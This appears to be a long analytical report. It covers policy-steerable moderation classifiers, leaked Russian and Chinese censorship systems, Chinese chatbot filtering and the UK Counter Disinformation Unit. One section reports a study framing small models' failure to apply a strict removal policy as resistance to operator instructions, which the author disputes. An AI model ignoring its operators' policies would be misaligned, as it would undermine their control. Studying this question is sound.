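
### CoPE, a model trained to have no opinion

In a policy-steerable classifier, a written policy replaces much of the labeller's role. Developers train the classifier on posts paired with policies, so it learns to estimate the probability that a post breaks the policy supplied with it.

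Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, explain in detail how to build a classifier that follows whatever policy it is given. A language model has already learned roughly what hate speech looks like, so it can score well on most hate speech policies while ignoring their text. To prevent this, they use what they call contradictory example training, which shows the model the same post many times with different policies and different correct answers. One policy might ban even subtle slights against a long list of groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A mildly insulting post breaks the first policy but not the second. A model that ignores the policies will give the same answer both times and get one wrong, so it can only do well by following the text.

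The researchers intended the model to absorb no coherent set of values from this data. Whether a policy was wise was, in their words, "immaterial to the training process". What they needed was policies clear enough to have one right answer for each post, and they had a procedure for writing them:

1. A person drafts a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
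2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, labels a set of posts under each wording.
3. People examine the posts where the two labels differ, and revise the policy to remove the ambiguity.
4. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. In the fourth step, it measures how well the labels from one wording reproduce the labels from the other.

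The team did this in seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They wrote a moderate policy for each, then variants that were much stricter or more permissive. In some areas, they also wrote variants that differed by a single definition, such as whether one group counted as protected. That produced roughly 15 to 25 policies from a single starting point. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

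The resulting classifier takes a policy and a post and returns a 1 or a 0, in under a fifth of a second on an Nvidia A100 processor. It runs on one graphics card, which the paper calls "consumer-grade", although its example, Nvidia's L40S, is a data-centre product. A municipal police force could easily afford this hardware. At a fifth of a second per post, one processor handling one post at a time would need about 230 days for the 100 million posts in our example, so about 230 processors could do it in a day.

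The researchers compared CoPE with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, using policies and posts that they had kept out of the training data:

| Content | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, the team's own test | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, the public Ethos benchmark | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

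CoPE's lead on hate speech disappears on Ethos, a dataset other people built, so the in-house figures may somewhat overstate its accuracy. Its weakest result is on harassment, where 31% of its flags were wrong and it missed 22% of violations. GPT-4o did far worse on harassment only because it flagged so little, catching 17% of the harassing posts. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether their harassment data was inconsistent or the category is harder. It may well be harder, since an insult that would be bullying if aimed at a classmate can be ordinary politics when aimed at a minister.

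None of these figures measures how well CoPE detects disinformation, which is defined by whether a claim is false and what its author intended. The team deliberately left out any policy that would require the model to judge either. They also tested only English, so CoPE's accuracy in Russian or Bengali is unmeasured.

This limitation does little to protect a government's critics. A model needs facts from outside the post to apply the policy "Flag any post that makes a false claim about the health ministry", but it can apply "Flag any post that accuses the health ministry of incompetence or dishonesty" just by reading the post, which is what CoPE's developers trained it to do. A policy-steerable model could therefore be better at finding dissent than disinformation. This is an inference from how the model works, because none of the seven test areas involved criticism of officials, and the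 harassment result is a reason for some doubt.

The model labels every post 1 or 0, even under a vague policy. A policy against "undermining national unity" would probably fail the developers' 0.9 check, because two wordings of it would produce different labels, but a censor can use the model without running that check.

CoPE's developers cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavoured political, social or religious speech, and they acknowledge that CoPE could make such systems more effective. Their main suggested safeguard is a restrictive licence, which depends on courts to enforce it.

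### gpt-oss-safeguard and the models of 2026

OpenAI released a comparable tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, two months before the CoPE paper. Anyone can download it in either of two sizes, with about 120 billion or 20 billion parameters. TechInformed, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Like CoPE, gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and an item of content, but it also writes out a chain of reasoning before it gives a verdict, which CoPE does not.

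The model's reasoning helps an honest developer see where a policy is unclear, but it could also give a ministry a fluent explanation of why each post broke the rules. That explanation may be unreliable, since OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, then the company's leading general model. Accuracy on a single policy would be much higher. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform these models. A deployer who already has that many labels may therefore do better by fine-tuning a classifier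 than by writing a new policy.

Neither model can check facts from memory. Without internet access, they correctly answered 14% and 7% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. A deployer who asked them to flag "false claims" without supplying any facts would get guesses.

In May 2026 Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, released a successor with the same weakness. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* states that the model can't make judgements that need outside verification, such as misinformation, "unless explicitly defined in the provided context". The model accepts about 256,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, enough for a book, so a deployer can paste in a long list of claims to treat as false. If the list comes from independent fact-checkers, the result is a useful matching tool. If it comes from the ministry's press office, the model will mark whatever contradicts the ministry, and the ministry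 will have the same role as the labeller at the start of this section, but through the prompt.

Accuracy has improved only slightly. On Zentropi's own test, the new model's average F1 is 0.81, compared with 0.80 for the original CoPE, 0.78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Harassment is still difficult, with an F1 of 0.72. Zentropi tells users to reset their thresholds when they upgrade, because the new model tends to give more extreme scores. A deployer who kept the old thresholds would change who gets flagged without meaning to.

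Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, is smaller still, with 3 billion parameters. The user writes the policy as a yes-or-no question and can set the strictness in words, for instance by telling the model it is a strict moderator with a low tolerance. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) defends this flexibility on the grounds that no single set of categories is correct for every product, and a games forum and a mental-health service do need different ones. Shieldstral supports 12 languages, including Russian, Chinese and Arabic, though Mistral cautions that its reliability varies between them. In Mistral's test on unfamiliar policies, it reached an F1 of 91.3%, behind 94.1% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. That test used matched pairs of violating and non-violating texts, so it didn't reproduce the rarity of violations that hurt the model so badly on Bluesky.

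Cost still limits the use of slower models. ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open safety tools, says that running a good classifier on every post has historically been slow or expensive, especially with models that reason at length. Majumdar's team paid between $26 and $49 to have Google's Gemini 3.5 judge 4,000 posts, depending on how much of the policy they included. At that rate, our 100 million posts would cost between $650,000 and $1.2 million. OpenAI lowers its own costs by using a small, fast classifier to select which items the reasoning model examines, and a government could do the same.

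### How faithfully models follow a new policy

Rewriting a model's policy is a weak form of control unless the model applies even unusual policies. Some developers state this as a design goal. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, specifies that its model must enforce any newly added rule and may pass whatever the policy doesn't mention. Tests suggest that developers have only partly achieved this goal.

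In *LPG* (2026), researchers took posts that broke one rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the right answer became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised moderation model, did so in only 36%, apparently because it kept applying a built-in standard of harm regardless of the policy. Llama Guard, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, was similarly inflexible on Bluesky. Majumdar and colleagues found that, even when given Bluesky's rules, it was less accurate than the general model Meta built it from.

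When Majumdar's team gave models only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's labels, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging. By the same logic, a model told only to remove "harmful narratives" should flag more ordinary speech than one given a long policy with exceptions for satire and opinion, even if the official who wrote the instruction meant no harm.

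The test closest to our subject concerns medical misinformation. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to remove or allow 500 health claims without giving them any criteria. They then gave the models a strict policy of removing any claim without clear mainstream medical support and removing when in doubt. Under this policy, Llama removed 10.2% of the claims it had previously allowed, and Mistral removed 67.4%.

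Barreto and colleagues interpret the Llama result as strong resistance to the operator's instructions. That seems overstated, because many of the claims Llama refused to remove were true, and under the researchers' own answer key, true claims should stay up even when the policy is strict. Their finding that fine-tuning on up to 1,500 examples often made resistance worse has the same problem, because a fine-tuned model that correctly left a true claim alone would count as resisting.

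The breakdown by type of claim is more informative. Under the strict policy, Llama removed 17% of the false claims it had first allowed and 6% of the true ones, while Mistral removed 83% and 63%. Llama's decisions therefore changed little, but Mistral removed most of the true claims it had previously allowed, even though the policy did not call for removing true claims. Both models are old and small, and newer ones would probably separate true claims from false ones better, but a ministry that wanted to remove accurate criticism would have no reason to wait for them.

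## What do leaked files show about state systems in Russia and China?

Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, was trying to build classifiers for political criticism several years before the models above existed. The evidence comes from the Cyberpartisans, a group of Belarusian hackers who spent months inside the network of the regulator's General Radio Frequency Centre (GRFC), which searches the internet for banned content. In November 2022 they announced that they had copied more than two terabytes of files, which they passed to journalists. The GRFC confirmed the attack but denied that the hackers had reached classified information.

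### The planned system

*Inside the Censorship Machine*, by the independent Russian investigative outlet IStories, gives the fullest description of the design. IStories had access to over two million of the leaked documents, images and emails.

The system was to start with a crawler, a program that automatically collects text, images, audio and video from social networks, news sites and search results. The crawler would pass everything to the Unified Analysis Module, a set of neural networks for picking out banned material. Three named projects would supply most of the system's abilities:

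- MIR would read text. Its developers wanted it to identify people and organisations, judge whether a post mentioned them favourably, trace the post to its source and find copies of blocked sites.
- Oculus would read images and video. The target was 200,000 images a day, whereas staff had been checking 106 images and 101 videos a day by hand, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus* (2023).
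- Vepr ("wild boar") would look for "points of information tension", forecast how they might spread and alert the security agencies.

Meduza's *A ‘Wild Boar’ trained by Yandex* gives the official definition of a tension point as socially significant information spread "in the guise of true facts" that endangers public safety. This closely resembles Russia's 2020 pandemic law, which punished false information "disguised as truthful". But GRFC staff used the term much more loosely in everyday reports. Instructions quoted in IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* give forest fires, an influx of refugees and the appointment of a new governor as examples. These are events that make local people angry at the president, rather than false claims.

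Vepr also needed a model of whom to protect and who was likely to break the rules. The developers had to agree on this model with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

### The 101 topics

The leaked files include a list of 101 monitoring topics. GRFC staff were already writing reports on many of them, partly by hand, and Roskomnadzor planned to move most of that work to Vepr. The table shows the five headings with the most topics, and the other 22 topics come under eight smaller headings.

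| Heading | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Destabilisation of Russian society | 23 | Criticism of schools, healthcare and living standards |
| Illegal information | 21 | Child pornography; the news outlet The Insider; Alexei Navalny's supporters |
| Knowingly false information about the war | 15 | Killing of civilians; army losses; Putin's health |
| Opposition sentiments | 13 | Protests; the mood in each federal district |
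| Nationalism | 7 | Discontent with migration policy |

Only 18 of the 101 topics come under a heading about falsehood: the 15 on the war and three on Covid-19. Some of the rest are ordinary police matters, such as phishing sites and threats of school shootings. But the heading that covers child pornography also names several independent news outlets, whatever they publish.

Even the topics about "fakes" mostly name subjects rather than specific claims. "Killing of civilians" would cover both an invented massacre and an accurate report of a real one. "Mass mobilization" is listed as knowingly false information, although Putin announced a partial mobilisation in September 2022. A Covid topic, the "inefficiency and harmfulness" of Russian vaccines, would cover both a dangerous hoax and a disappointing trial result. A classifier trained on posts sorted this way would learn to recognise the subject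 rather than the falsehood. In the earlier notation, *b*, the rate at which the labeller calls true posts false, would be close to 1 for reports of civilian deaths.

### Who labelled the data

In the summer of 2022, specialists in the GRFC's monitoring department labelled posts, including calls for "riots", to train the text networks. Other employees labelled images for Oculus. The tags for images of the president included "Putin depicted as a crab" and "the president in a dumpster". These tags have nothing to do with falsehood, since such images mock the president and aren't meant to be taken literally.

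The GRFC also used Toloka, a service from the Russian technology company Yandex that pays members of the public to do small labelling tasks. It isn't clear which material the GRFC sent there. IStories and Meduza report that Yandex agreed to let the GRFC run more automated searches per day, but The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works* reports that Yandex refused.

The people labelling the data were already deciding what counted as fake. According to Meduza, some GRFC employees each logged between 100 and 300 "fake news" items a day in a spreadsheet. At 300 items, an eight-hour day allows 96 seconds to find, judge and record each one, which isn't enough time to check a report of shelling. The department also classed rumours about Putin's health as "fakes" and had job applicants monitor them as a test, though its staff presumably couldn't know whether the rumours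 were true.

This mostly manual work had large effects. An internal report covering the first ten months of the full-scale war recorded 150,000 deleted social media posts and 40,000 calls to protest. Meduza gives the number of "fakes" found as 169,000, while DFRLab's *Data leak suggests crackdown on anti-war social media posts* gives 160,000. The spreadsheets could have served as a large training set, but nothing published from the leak shows that anyone used them that way.

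### What the accuracy figures measure

An internal presentation compared the Unified Analysis Module with the GRFC's older method, dictionaries of suspicious words, as of January 2022:

| Type of text | Unified Analysis Module | Keyword dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Narcotics | 72% | 78% |
| Suicide | 60% | 50% |
| Child pornography | 79% | 34% |
| ISIL | 14% | 27% |
| Right Sector | 20% | 30% |
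| Hizb ut-Tahrir | Not yet available | 43% |

The presentation calls these figures "accuracy", but they appear to be precision, the share of automatic finds that a person confirmed as violations. On that reading, about six in seven of the module's ISIL flags were wrong. One likely reason is that news reports about ISIL use much of the same vocabulary as its propaganda. The figures don't measure how much banned material the module missed.

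The figures also don't show which method was better. The dictionary figures come from social networks, while the module seems to have searched Yandex results. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are in the material, so a difference between the two columns may reflect where each tool was used. The GRFC expected a combined system to reach at least 65% by December 2022.

None of the six categories covers criticism of the Russian government. Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group banned in Russia, comes closest to politics, and four in five of the module's flags for it were wrong. The GRFC wanted the networks to recognise insults to the president and "fakes about the president and the state" by 2023, but IStories found no evidence in the leak that they could. When managers demonstrated Oculus in February 2022, they showed it recognising cut wrists, banned symbols, people riding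 on the outside of trains and a person in a mask, but showed no results for protests.

A machine-learning expert who sat on the GRFC's advisory council told IStories that the plan was feasible in theory but unreasonably expensive, and that several hundred human moderators would be much cheaper. The expert also thought a coin toss would be more accurate than Vepr's political forecasts. This assessment was reasonable in 2022, but the cost argument is weaker now because classifiers that can apply a written policy have removed much of the labelling work. The argument about forecasting still seems sound, because classifying posts more accurately doesn't necessarily make protests easier to predict.

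### Russia since the leak

In February 2023, the month journalists reported on the leaked files, a GRFC representative told Russian media that Oculus was operational. DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023) relays the official claim that Oculus could detect calls for illegal mass events and "LGBT propaganda". Vepr's status is less certain. Meduza gave its planned launch as July 2023 and IStories as the end of 2024. www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026) describes both systems as in use.

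Claims about the performance of Russia's systems are hard to reconcile. According to The Bell's *AI-powered internet censorship*, Roskomnadzor's documents say that finding illegal content typically took three hours in 2023, and set a target of one hour by the end of 2026. They also set a target of cutting the error rate from 20% to 10%. But in January 2026, www1.ru reported that the regulator's head, Andrei Lipov, said AI had reduced the detection time from 48 hours to six. The three-hour and six-hour figures probably measure different things, since otherwise detection would have become slower after 2023. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Kremlin is intensifying digital repression* puts the effectiveness of Oculus and Vepr at about 60%, but Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the figure means little unless we know what it measures.

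The main new system of 2026 is a machine-learning filter for internet traffic, which cost 2.27 billion roubles. Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026), citing Forbes Russia, reports that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, runs the filter on its own infrastructure using a Russian-made model. The filter supplements the equipment that Roskomnadzor already uses on telecom networks to inspect and block traffic. Roskomnadzor has disclosed little else about the filter.

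This filter probably doesn't analyze what people write. *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей* (2026), published by the regional news site Псковская Лента Новостей, cites specialists who say the software may analyze the size of data packets, how regularly they travel and how long a connection lasts. These features can reveal a VPN, which disguises where traffic is going, but not whether an article is true. In January the analyst Leonid Konik had told www1.ru that machine learning would let the regulator block content by words and phrases. That would be difficult in the middle of a network, where encryption hides most text, but much easier for a crawler reading public pages.

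Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes a system built largely on traffic inspection, mobile internet shutdowns and state-controlled services. Blocking a whole site or switching off a city's mobile internet doesn't require a classifier for false claims.

### PAUK, the FSB's news assistant

A second leak concerns PAUK ("spider"), a project for the FSB's Second Service, which suppresses political opposition. In December 2025 hackers breached Mikord, a contractor in Kazan, and the files reached IStories through a group that helps Russians avoid conscription. IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) reconstructs the design from these documents:

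1. A crawler collects stories from an approved list of websites and Telegram channels.
2. The duty officer edits the stories, rates them from one to five and chooses which to include in a daily digest for FSB leaders.
3. The approved stories move to a network with no internet connection, alongside the FSB's own reports and scans.
4. Officers question a chatbot about the combined material. Its answer about a "person of interest" could include a phone number and a car's licence plate.

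Officers could also set alerts for phrases such as "a demonstration near the embassy". For the chatbot, Mikord planned to use Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which Russia has designated an extremist organisation. An FSB supervisor expected 30 users at first and perhaps 400 later.

This design includes no check on whether a story is true. The FSB seems to have wanted accurate news. IStories analysed nearly 5,000 items from real digests compiled between January 2024 and June 2025, and found that over 550 came from uncensored outlets, many in exile. In the first half of 2025, one item in six came from Activatica, which covers civic activism and repression. The Second Service relied on journalists persecuted by the state for news of protests over utility bills and ambulance stations. Filtering out everything Roskomnadzor calls fake would have made these digests much less useful.

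Mikord stopped work around autumn 2025. A source familiar with the project told IStories that the company couldn't deliver it on time, and *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that Mikord never delivered a working system. The failure may not have mattered much to the FSB, because the digests indicate that its Second Service already used a commercial monitoring product from the Russian company Kribrum.

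### A Chinese dataset with no known owner

The main leak from China reveals much less. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a dataset on an unsecured server. It held 133,000 items and about 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices. The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024, and each came with the same instructions for a large language model.

China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) quotes the prompt, which gives the model the role of a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model must sort each article into one of 38 categories for a public opinion monitoring service. Many categories are mundane, such as sports and culture, but military matters, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. The prompt therefore ranks subjects by sensitivity, but doesn't include a score for how subversive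 each article is.

The leaked Chinese system doesn't assess accuracy. The China Media Project, a research group that examined a small part of the data, found official announcements and sensational opinion pieces sorted only by subject. The category "Social developments" includes emergencies and people's complaints about their livelihoods. One article in the data gave advice to families of people the Shanghai police had detained without charge. Another, about friendly relations between Indian and Chinese soldiers, followed the official line.

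This dataset is the nearest real example of the policy-steerable classifier described earlier. When the researchers pasted the prompt and an article into ordinary Chinese chatbots, the chatbots returned a category in a machine-readable format, so the task did not require a specially trained model. The word "annotator" suggests that the output might have been labels for training a smaller, cheaper classifier, in which case a language model would have replaced the human labeller.

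The data's owner remains unknown. The server had links to Baidu, the Chinese search company, but the China Media Project couldn't confirm that Baidu produced the data. Monitoring public opinion is a commercial industry in China. In 2013, 57% of its clients were local governments, and others included companies watching their brands. The priority given to military news and Taiwan makes some official use likely, but a platform trying to comply with the rules might have written the same prompt. The files don't show whether anyone deleted a post or questioned its author as a result. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, said a model trained on such instructions would make state control more efficient.

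### Rumours and public order

Chinese law has a category for falsehood, the "rumour", but ties it closely to disorder. Since 2015 the criminal law has punished people who invent reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents and seriously disturb social order by spreading them online. A separate public security law lets police detain people for several days without trial for disturbing public order by spreading rumours.

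In principle, this link narrows the offences, because a harmless falsehood shouldn't count. But it also lets police start with the disturbance and give little attention to whether the statement was false. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for making untrue statements that disrupted social order. He had told former classmates in a private chat about seven cases of SARS. The disease was in fact Covid-19, which is caused by a related virus, but his warning was correct and important. The police withdrew the reprimand after he died of Covid-19.

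A classifier based on this idea of a rumour would need to predict which posts might cause trouble. The leaked prompt's category for livelihood complaints and emergencies would help make that prediction even if every complaint were true.

### Why China still needs human censors

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Nathan Law argues that repression weakens the software that enforces it. People who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, leaving fewer examples of open dissent from which a classifier can learn. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". Censors can add posts from freer platforms such as X, but people write differently there, and studies that simulated this remedy found that it didn't make up for the bias in the domestic data.

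For this reason, Law writes, AI scans first and people decide the ambiguous cases. He cites the research group InterSecLab's analysis of leaked material on the surveillance technology China exports, which describes human analysts reviewing alerts and adjusting the system's sensitivity. People also invent new forms of protest, such as the blank sheets of paper that demonstrators held up against Covid-19 restrictions.

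The data problem is most serious for a classifier that learns from labelled examples. A general language model needs fewer examples of dissent because it has been trained on a great deal of political argument and can follow a written policy. It would still struggle with a newly invented pun, but new expressions may not evade censorship for long. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the remarks rose on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and two users found that WeChat, a messaging app, silently dropped private messages containing the word for immortality. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a simple keyword filter can block a new expression once a human notices it.

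### How Chinese chatbots block answers

Better measurements exist for Chinese chatbots. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, studied filters that operate outside the language model. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked five services all 240 versions, five times each. They also recorded the decrypted traffic between the browser and the server, which let them see text that a service sent but then hid from the user.

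The table counts the questions that each service blocked at least once:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The researchers chose the questions to trigger censorship, so the totals don't indicate how often ordinary users run into a block. A service with a low total may still be restrictive, because the study excluded refusals and evasions that the model itself had learned. The totals vary widely, which suggests that each company makes many of its own decisions about how to meet the state's demands.

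Chatbot services can block the question, stop after a web search or cut off the answer. Four of the five services blocked the same questions in all five runs. In both forms of Chinese, these four rejected a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded reference to the date of the massacre, 4 June. Services blocked answers much less consistently. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer at least once, it did so in every run in only 29, probably because a chatbot words its answer differently each time.

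One exchange shows that these filters don't test whether an answer is false. When a user asked who leads China, Qwen generated a correct answer naming Xi Jinping. The service sent it to the user's computer, then replaced it on screen with a warning about inappropriate content. Xi's name probably triggered the warning, and any correct answer would include it.

### Which of these systems were repurposed?

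None of these files shows an anti-disinformation classifier being repurposed against critics. The plans for Vepr and MIR included political targets from the start, with "fakes" as one category among many. The Chinese chatbot filters were also purpose-built, to help companies comply with China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values". PAUK was an intelligence tool. The owner of the Chinese dataset is unknown, but the purpose stated in the prompt is monitoring.

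Oculus is a less clear case. On 17 February 2022, a week before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its developers expanded its list of violations to include insults to the president and calls to overthrow the government. But the system had not yet launched, and according to internal presentations, its main goal was to recognize protest.

Roskomnadzor's register of banned sites is a better Russian example of a system whose scope has widened, though it is older and has little to do with disinformation. The regulator has kept it since 2012, under laws that officials justified as protecting children. In 2025 it blocked 1.289 million pages, 59% more than the year before, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026). These included 155,600 cases of child pornography, but also 170,300 of LGBTQ+ content and more than 93,000 about tools for getting around censorship.

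Brand Analytics, which sells commercial software, is the closest match to a tool sold to a new kind of customer. It advertises a service that "helps to listen to the customer". Each day it sent the GRFC anti-war posts, posts critical of Putin and reports of civilian deaths. The software needed only a different list of names and topics to follow for this use. GRFC staff used the material in reports for the security agencies and the presidential administration.

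## What happened when democratic governments monitored disinformation at home?

Britain's government, like Russia's, paid a private company to monitor social media, but the people it noticed faced far milder consequences. The Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU), which ministers set up in 2019 inside the department for culture and media, was responsible for this work. The UK government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*, published in June 2023, describes the unit's job as understanding false narratives that threaten public health, public safety or national security. Its examples include claims that bleach cures Covid-19 and, later, Russian denials of the Bucha massacre in Ukraine.

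The CDU couldn't order anyone to remove anything. Its staff could publish a rebuttal. They could also refer a post to a platform if the post created a demonstrable risk in one of those three areas and they judged that it broke the platform's terms. The platform then decided what to do.

A second team, the Rapid Response Unit (RRU) in the Cabinet Office, tracked media and social media coverage of government policy from 2018 until August 2022. Critics and newspapers often treat the two units as one, which makes it hard to tell which unit did what.

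### Who appeared in the reports

Most of the evidence comes from Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns to close such units. Dozens of public figures worked with the group to file subject access requests, which require an organisation to give people the personal data it holds on them. The group also used freedom of information requests. The table lists some of the cases from its report *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023) and later publications.

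| Person | Who recorded the comment | What the person had said or done |
|---|---|---|
| David Davis, Conservative MP | RRU | Called vaccine passports discriminatory |
| Andy Burnham, mayor of Greater Manchester | RRU | Opposed local lockdowns |
| Carl Heneghan, Oxford professor | RRU | Asked whether the "rule of 6" was an arbitrary number |
| Julia Hartley-Brewer, journalist | CDU or a contractor | Interviewed a woman who had suffered during lockdown |
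| Alex de Figueiredo, vaccine researcher | A CDU contractor | Questioned vaccinating all children |
| Mark Johnson, Big Brother Watch | Logically, for the CDU | Shared a petition against vaccine passports |

Some of the comments were about subjects other than the pandemic. According to Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth* campaign page, an "Election Disinformation Report" included the Green MP Caroline Lucas for calling Boris Johnson a liar, and other reports covered criticism of NATO and of the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

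The London start-up Logically, which sells AI-based monitoring, received more than £1 million in public contracts to help the CDU. The company included Johnson's tweet in a "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report". The tweet linked to a petition on the House of Commons website, where parliamentary officials check petitions before publishing them. Big Brother Watch doesn't establish whether a classifier picked out the tweet or an analyst found it by searching for "vaccine passports". The case shows that a disinformation contractor collected lawful political speech, but it isn't evidence of a particular fault in a model.

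De Figueiredo's case is a more troubling example of labelling. He led the statistical work at the Vaccine Confidence Project, which studies why people distrust vaccines, and he was writing about his own subject. According to Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023), the government's vaccine advisers had initially advised against offering the vaccine to all teenagers. A contractor that treats current policy as the standard of truth will label an expert a source of misinformation for holding a view that was official until recently.

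### Mentioned, flagged or removed

Someone named in a report hasn't necessarily had a post referred to a platform, and a platform may leave up a post that is referred to it. The disclosures provide strong evidence that people were named in reports, but weak evidence that their posts were referred to platforms or taken down.

Everyone in the table appeared in government or contractor documents, but no published case shows that the CDU referred an MP's or a journalist's post to a platform. Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government’s rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* (2024) says the unit flagged posts by senior politicians for removal, but it gives no source. Big Brother Watch, which has good reason to publicise such a case, describes the politicians only as appearing in reports. The word "flagged" probably caused the confusion, since staff also used it for alerting colleagues.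 For example, the RRU flagged Heneghan's article in The Spectator by sending it round Whitehall.

The best figure on referrals comes from Twitter, which told Big Brother Watch that 42% of the CDU's reports concerned content that broke its terms. That precision, measured against Twitter's rules rather than the truth, is low for a unit that was supposed to check those rules before referring anything, especially as Twitter's policy on Covid misinformation was broad. But Twitter's moderators could also have been wrong, and without a total we don't know whether the CDU reported fifty posts or fifty thousand, or how many Twitter removed.

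The government states in its fact sheet that the RRU never had any contact with social media companies. But on 10 April 2020, a member of the RRU emailed Facebook, asking it to "urgently" delete a post by a courier who had said he would be delivering Covid tests the next morning. A Cabinet Office disclosure lists at least six such requests that month. The courier's post was apparently true. Officials may have had a fair concern about the security of the delivery, but that has nothing to do with disinformation.

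Officials could also act on a report without involving a platform. In November 2020 the RRU alerted the health department to a Daily Mail article that questioned the government's epidemic modelling. It warned that the claims "could affect compliance" with restrictions. The department publicly called the article misleading, then deleted its tweet after a row about ministers attacking the press.

### The government's reply

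Ministers answered that the CDU tracked narratives, not individuals. In July 2023, the minister Viscount Camrose told the House of Lords that the unit did not monitor politicians or political debate, and did not refer content from politicians or journalists to platforms (Hansard, 2023). Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, said she had found herself in the files despite playing no part in pro-Russian or anti-vaccine activity. Camrose replied that prominent people naturally appear in departmental media summaries, and that a subject access request would pick up those mentions.

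That answer is a good one for much of the RRU's work. Any press office reads what the opposition says, and a government that didn't know why people objected to lockdowns would have governed worse. But the answer is a poor defence of filing an MP's opinion in a document with "disinformation" in its title, because colleagues who read the file will tend to treat the opinion as a threat instead of an argument.

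The distinction between monitoring narratives and monitoring individuals also protects individuals less than ministers implied. A search for posts opposing vaccine passports will find the people who oppose them, even if nobody types in a name. It therefore matters who chooses the topics. According to a letter from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), ministers agreed both the CDU's areas of focus and the specific monitoring categories within each. So the politicians whose policies people were criticising also approved the list of topics. The planners of Russia's Vepr also worked from a topic list, but its reports went to security agencies in a country that jails people for such posts.

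In the same letter, from August 2023, the regulator closed its inquiry without action. It had considered only data protection law, not free expression. It relied on the department's own account and noted that the unit had a privacy notice, an impact assessment and a contract with its outside analysts. The barrister Gavin Millar concluded in a commentary for Big Brother Watch that the interference with free expression was "likely to have been unlawful" in many of the cases, and told the Law Gazette that he could see no clear statutory basis for it. No court has tested his view of these cases.

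Secrecy made all of this hard to settle. Big Brother Watch sent at least 20 freedom of information requests about the CDU. The department refused 19 and answered the other with heavily redacted minutes. MPs asked 19 times how much content the unit had flagged, and ministers never told them. Camrose justified this by saying that details would help hostile states, although a yearly total of referrals seems unlikely to help them much.

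### New name, written limits

In October 2023 the CDU became the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT). According to UK Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025), the new name reflected a revised remit focused on risks to public safety and national security. Public health, which had caused most of the controversy, was no longer listed separately.

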